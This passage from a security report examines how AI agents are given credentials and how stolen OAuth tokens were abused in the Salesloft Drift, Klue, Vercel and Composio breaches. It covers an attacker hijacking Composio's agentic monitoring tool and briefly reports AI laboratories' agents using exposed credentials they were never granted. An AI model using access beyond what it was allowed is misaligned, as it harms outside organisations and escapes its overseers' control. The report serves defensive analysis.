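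The comments that NIST collected come from a wider group and support the same conclusion. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords, including those for work accounts. It also reports that developers use long-lived keys, because this is often the fastest way to get an agent running, and often leave them readable in configuration files and logs. NIST doesn't sell monitoring products, but its post gives no counts, and people who respond to a request for comments on agent security probably already see a problem. The comments are good evidence that these bad practices exist and that specialists know about them, but they don't show whether the practices occur in a tenth of organisations or in most.

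A better survey would ask companies for facts they can look up, such as when they last removed an agent's permission because it was unused. It is harder to give a flattering answer to that than to a question about how concerned they are about unmanaged access. An official statistics agency or a regulator could ask a random sample of firms, including firms with no security team, which vendors have little reason to survey.

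### How much of their access agents use

Surveys would still only record what companies believe. An audit could compare the permissions an agent holds with the ones it has used, and data holders and deployers already have much of the information needed in their logs. There is no public evidence of this kind for agents in real organisations. The closest substitute is an analysis of commercial connectors by MiniScope's developers, which compared the requested access with lists of tools, not with what any company's agents did.

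The basic calculation is simple. If G is the set of operations that an agent's credential allows and U is the set it used during the audit, the unused share is

|G \ U| / |G|.

This result can include unused access that the company had no way to remove. In the earlier cloud drive example, the assistant needed three methods, to list, read and save files. The full-access scope allowed 30 methods, so 90% would go unused. The narrowest pair of scopes that covered the task would allow 16 methods (assuming the two don't overlap), and 13 of them, or 81%, would still go unused. An auditor who saw only the 81% figure might blame the company for access it couldn't reduce. A fair audit would therefore also report the smallest unused share that the data holder's scopes permit, and hold the company responsible only for the difference.

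An audit can also be too short to show which permissions an agent needs. The finance manager's assistant mails a report to the auditor once a quarter, so a 30-day audit could class its permission to send mail as unused. If the company then removed that permission, the assistant couldn't send the next report. A permission that is used may also be unnecessary, because an agent may have chosen a more powerful tool than the task required, and a log would still record that access as used. Whoever runs the audit would have to check a sample of tasks to find such cases.

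### How long it takes to cut an agent off

Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent's identity and replacing its credentials, but it doesn't say how long this takes. There are no published measurements from real organisations either. The technical delays are fairly easy to calculate, but people could take much longer. Somebody has to notice the problem, work out which agent is responsible, find all its credentials and reach a person with the authority to revoke them. A company without a list of its agents could spend days identifying the agent and finding its credentials.

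A drill could measure most of this cheaply. The company would set up a test agent with realistic permissions, have it make a harmless request every few seconds, and ask the security team to cut it off without telling them where its credentials are. The drill would measure the time from that instruction to the last request that any service accepts. If a sub-agent keeps making requests after the team believes it has cut off all access, the drill has also uncovered a grant missing from the company's records.

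## What have breaches through granted access shown?

Companies seldom publish how long it takes them to cut off access, but a breach can force them to. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers broke into a vendor and stole tokens that other people had granted it. The Salesloft Drift and Klue cases involved ordinary integrations between business applications, while the Vercel and Composio cases involved products built for AI agents.

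Breaches that didn't involve agents are still relevant to them because the attackers used the same kind of grant. A thief who has an agent's token can usually use it without the agent, so his requests bypass the permission prompts, standing rules and automated reviewers in the agent's software. Only the token's scopes and the data holder's own checks limit him.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a website chatbot from Salesloft, a sales software company. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025), attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account at some point between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

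Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They copied records in bulk and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations.

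Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift to let website visitors contact it, reconstructed its own case from logs:

| Date in August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The attacker logs in with Drift's credential and lists every type of record |
| 13–14 | The attacker queries support cases and counts accounts, contacts and users |
| 16 | The attacker counts the support cases |
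| 17 | The attacker copies the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes the connection |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and revokes its client credentials |

Revocation therefore came after the attacker had finished using the access. The stolen text also contained other credentials, because customers sometimes paste keys into support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Revoking Drift's access did not disable those tokens, since each was a separate credential.

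Neither Google nor Cloudflare lists the scopes Drift held, but the attacker's queries show they were broad. A chatbot that puts visitors in touch with a company may need to look up an existing customer or open a support case, but it probably doesn't need to export the text of support cases.

Exposure varied among other Drift customers. Sophos (2025), a security company, had never connected Drift to Salesforce, which it says significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Elastic (2025), a search software company, found that its Salesforce records were unaffected but that one email account had been exposed through a separate integration called Drift Email. Google confirmed on 28 August that the thieves had used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. The thieves couldn't reach other mailboxes at the same companies, because each connection covered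 only the account it was set up for. The vendor and the thieves were the same in each case, so these differences are good evidence that how much a company connects affects its exposure.

The Drift Email case also shows that a vendor can revoke too little access. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected, and Google revoked the email tokens only after its own investigation found otherwise.

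### Klue

Klue sells market intelligence, and its Battlecards product connects to customers' sales records. On 11 June 2026, attackers used a compromised GitHub token to add code to Klue's integration service, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). The code collected credentials for customers' accounts, including Salesforce access and refresh tokens. CrowdStrike, the security firm that Klue hired, could not determine how the attackers got the GitHub token.

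Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, traces the entry to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never switched off. BetaKit reports that the credential dated from a limited pilot in 2022. It may be the same credential as the GitHub token, but the published accounts don't establish that. If it was, Klue lost its customers' tokens through access that nobody had needed for years.

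Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and alerted Klue on 12 June. Klue reports that it replaced the OAuth credentials that morning. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) instead reports that Klue cut off access to Salesforce on 12 June and revoked all customers' credentials on 13 June. Datadog's earliest evidence of the attack is from 12:56 UTC on 11 June. On either account, the thieves had access for a day or two, compared with 12 days in the Drift case. Salesforce disabled its own side of the integration on 17 June, according to Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* (2026).

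The faster response still came too late for several customers. Extortion emails began arriving on 16 June. On 22 June, the thieves published Huntress's data, which included business contacts, prices and notes on sales. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, listed more than a dozen organisations that had confirmed they were affected.

Klue doesn't list the scopes it held. Huntress believes that the thieves exported everything the connection could read, useful or not. One file came from a payment integration that Huntress had installed but never used, and contained little more than dates. Datadog saw some of the thieves' queries fail, in some cases because the account had no permission to read a table. There, a limit at the data holder blocked the queries even though the thieves had a valid token, and nobody had to detect them first.

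Huntress and FINRA advise victims to end active sessions as well as revoke the integration. Datadog found that the thieves had used refresh tokens in some customers' environments, so short-lived access tokens would not have kept them out for long.

### Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. One of its employees used a work account to sign up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite, which let AI agents act in a user's other applications. The employee granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings apparently let an employee grant permissions this broad. One person's decision therefore affected the whole company, which may not have known about it.

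Context.ai detected an intruder in its cloud environment in March 2026. It hired CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product. On 19 April, partly from information Vercel supplied, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down a vendor's servers doesn't cancel tokens that Google has issued, and Context.ai's statement doesn't mention any being revoked in March. Trend Micro (2026) traces the breach to a malware infection at Context.ai around February, which the statement also omits.

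According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, settings in which developers often store passwords and keys. The attacker decrypted the variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive".

Neither company has published when the attacker first used the token, or who revoked it and when. The theft happened before the shutdown in March and the companies disclosed the theft on 19 April, so the token could have remained usable for several weeks. Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts and closed the incident on 16 October.

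Revoking the employee's grant could not protect secrets that the attacker had already read. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not be enough. A stolen database password still works after the customer's Vercel account is deleted, so customers had to replace each secret at the service that used it.

This access was granted for an AI agent, but the agent had no known part in the theft. The attacker used the token directly, so even a perfectly behaved agent would not have prevented the theft. Limiting the grant to a few documents would probably have prevented most of the harm, although neither company explains exactly how the attacker used the token to take control of the account. An administrator's rule blocking broad grants to unapproved applications would also have helped, without relying on each employee to read the consent screen.

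### Composio

Composio is a credential intermediary that connects AI agents to other services. Its customers build products with agents, and when users of those products connect accounts such as GitHub or Gmail, Composio stores the credentials.

Composio had an internal agentic tool that monitored its systems and reported failing connectors. On 21 May 2026, an attacker took control of that tool and used it to reach automated repair systems that had more access, according to Composio (2026). The attacker could eventually run code in the environment where Composio executes agents' tools. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the attacker went through a company's own agentic software. Composio doesn't say whether the attacker manipulated a language model or exploited an ordinary software flaw. Either way, the monitoring tool would have been much less useful to the attacker if it could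 not influence the repair systems.

The published list of leaked connections adds up to 5,042, of which 5,001 were to GitHub. Composio puts this at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to 5,241 API keys in a cache. This one break-in exposed thousands of people's accounts, and most of those people had probably never dealt with Composio directly.

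Composio hasn't published the scopes of the leaked connections, so outsiders can't tell how much the attacker could do with each one. Some may have been as broad as GitHub's `repo`. One leaked token belonged to Composio itself and gave access to its production code. The attacker also used some Composio employees' Gmail tokens to get into further internal systems, which let people sign in through an emailed link. Permission to read someone's mail can therefore work like a password for other services, which few people would guess from a consent screen that asks for access to mail.

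Composio asked customers to check their GitHub activity from a period of about eight hours on 21 May. It revoked the leaked connections and then all of its users' GitHub tokens. By 24 May, it had revoked tokens across roughly 100 services. It also deleted every Composio API key created before late on 22 May, because it couldn't be sure which ones the attacker had taken. Customers had to install new keys before their products would work again.

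Composio could not revoke every credential. It had no way to cancel most of the API keys that users had pasted in from other services. Google's system also rejected requests to revoke tokens for some applications that a company's administrator had approved, although the tokens still worked. Composio estimates that the connections it couldn't revoke made up under 5% of the total, and it asked more than 50 providers to cancel credentials themselves. It also warned customers that deleting a connection in its product doesn't guarantee that the token stops working.

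After the Composio breach, people using Hyperagent or Hatz AI had to wait for both Composio and the product's maker to act before they knew to check their GitHub accounts. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that Hyperagent learned late on 21 May that the breach had affected some of its customers' GitHub tokens. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* says that Composio first indicated that Hatz AI was unaffected, then recommended on 23 May that all users reset every connected account. Hatz AI switched off the integrations and revoked keys where it could.

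### Grants obtained by deception

Attackers can gain access without breaking into a vendor by tricking users into approving it, as they did in the EvilTokens campaign of 2026. The approval came from the account's owner, so the service issued valid tokens.

Changing the password did not end the attackers' access, because OAuth tokens keep working unless the service cancels them too. Otherwise, the victim or an administrator has to revoke the tokens or delete the grant. This step is easy to miss because most people would first change the password after a break-in.

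Narrow default scopes do little to prevent this kind of deception, because the attacker decides what to request. A company can do more by restricting which applications its employees may approve. The deception works without an AI agent, but connecting an agent requires the same kind of approval, and a user who often connects new tools may see nothing unusual in another request.

In separate incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' agents used exposed credentials at outside organisations. Nobody had granted the agents that access, so narrower grants would not have prevented these incidents.

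### Which controls would have limited the damage

| Case | Narrower access | Shorter lifetimes for customers' tokens | Monitoring | Faster revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Would have reduced what the thieves could copy | Little help if they also held refresh tokens | Had more than four days to detect the attacker at Cloudflare | Would have helped Cloudflare only before 17 August |
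| Klue | Stopped some of the thieves' queries | Little help, for the same reason | Salesforce raised the alarm within about a day | Happened quickly, but after thieves had copied data |
| Vercel | Probably the most useful control | Unclear without dates | Unclear without dates | Might have helped if Context.ai had recognised the token theft in March |
| Composio | Would have helped on the internal tool; unclear for customers' connections | Little help if the thief also took refresh tokens | Found the attacker within hours | Limited by credentials that Composio could not revoke |
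| EvilTokens | Little help, because the attacker chooses the request | Little help if the attacker has a refresh token | Could reveal an unfamiliar application | Ends access if somebody revokes the right grant |

The speed of copying explains why revocation so often came too late. Let D be the amount of data that a stolen token can reach, r the rate at which a thief can copy it, and T the time from his first access until someone cuts him off. The amount he can steal is at most

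min(D, r · T).

At Cloudflare, the thief needed about 3.4 minutes to copy the case text (D / r), while T was nearly eight days. If the thief had started copying immediately, shortening T to one hour would not have reduced the loss. Limiting the connection to a tenth of the cases would have cut the loss by 90%, even if nobody had noticed the theft.

The thief spent more than four days exploring Cloudflare's records before copying anything in bulk, so an alert about a login from an unfamiliar IP address could have led someone to stop him in time. Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for such logins and limiting the IP addresses an integration can connect from. An address restriction needs no human response, so it could have blocked the thief's first attempt unless he was working from the vendor's own systems. Composio introduced similar restrictions for its API keys as part of its incident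 response.

Shorter lifetimes would have helped more for the vendors' own credentials than for their customers' tokens. Attackers got into both Salesloft and Klue through GitHub, and at Klue they used a personal access token, which can stay valid for a long time. Klue has since blocked these tokens and moved to credentials that expire automatically. Salesloft has also removed personal access tokens for its source code. If Klue's forgotten credential had expired when the pilot ended, the attackers would at least have had to find another way in.

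### How far the cases can be generalised

We can't tell from these cases how often thieves abuse grants, because nobody has published the number of grants in use and thefts may go undetected. Composio's 0.3% is the share of its connections that leaked in one attack, so it can't be used to estimate how many grants leaked elsewhere. The number of victims in a single case can also be uncertain. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected in the Klue case, while another group named nearly 200 in an unverified claim.

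The companies involved also wrote many of these accounts themselves, at a time when customers might leave or sue. Context.ai emphasises that Vercel's settings permitted the broad grant, and Vercel emphasises that the breach began at Context.ai. Both points can be true, but outsiders can't check how much each contributed. None of the four vendors has published a full list of the scopes the thieves obtained, so the case for narrower scopes rests on what the thieves read and on comparisons such as the one involving Sophos.

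The public record mostly omits breaches that narrow access prevented, because a company that lost nothing has little reason to publish a report. It also omits many failures that involve no attacker. If an agent uses valid access to answer a question in a shared channel and the wrong colleague reads the answer, there is no stolen token to trace, and often nobody knows there is anything to report.
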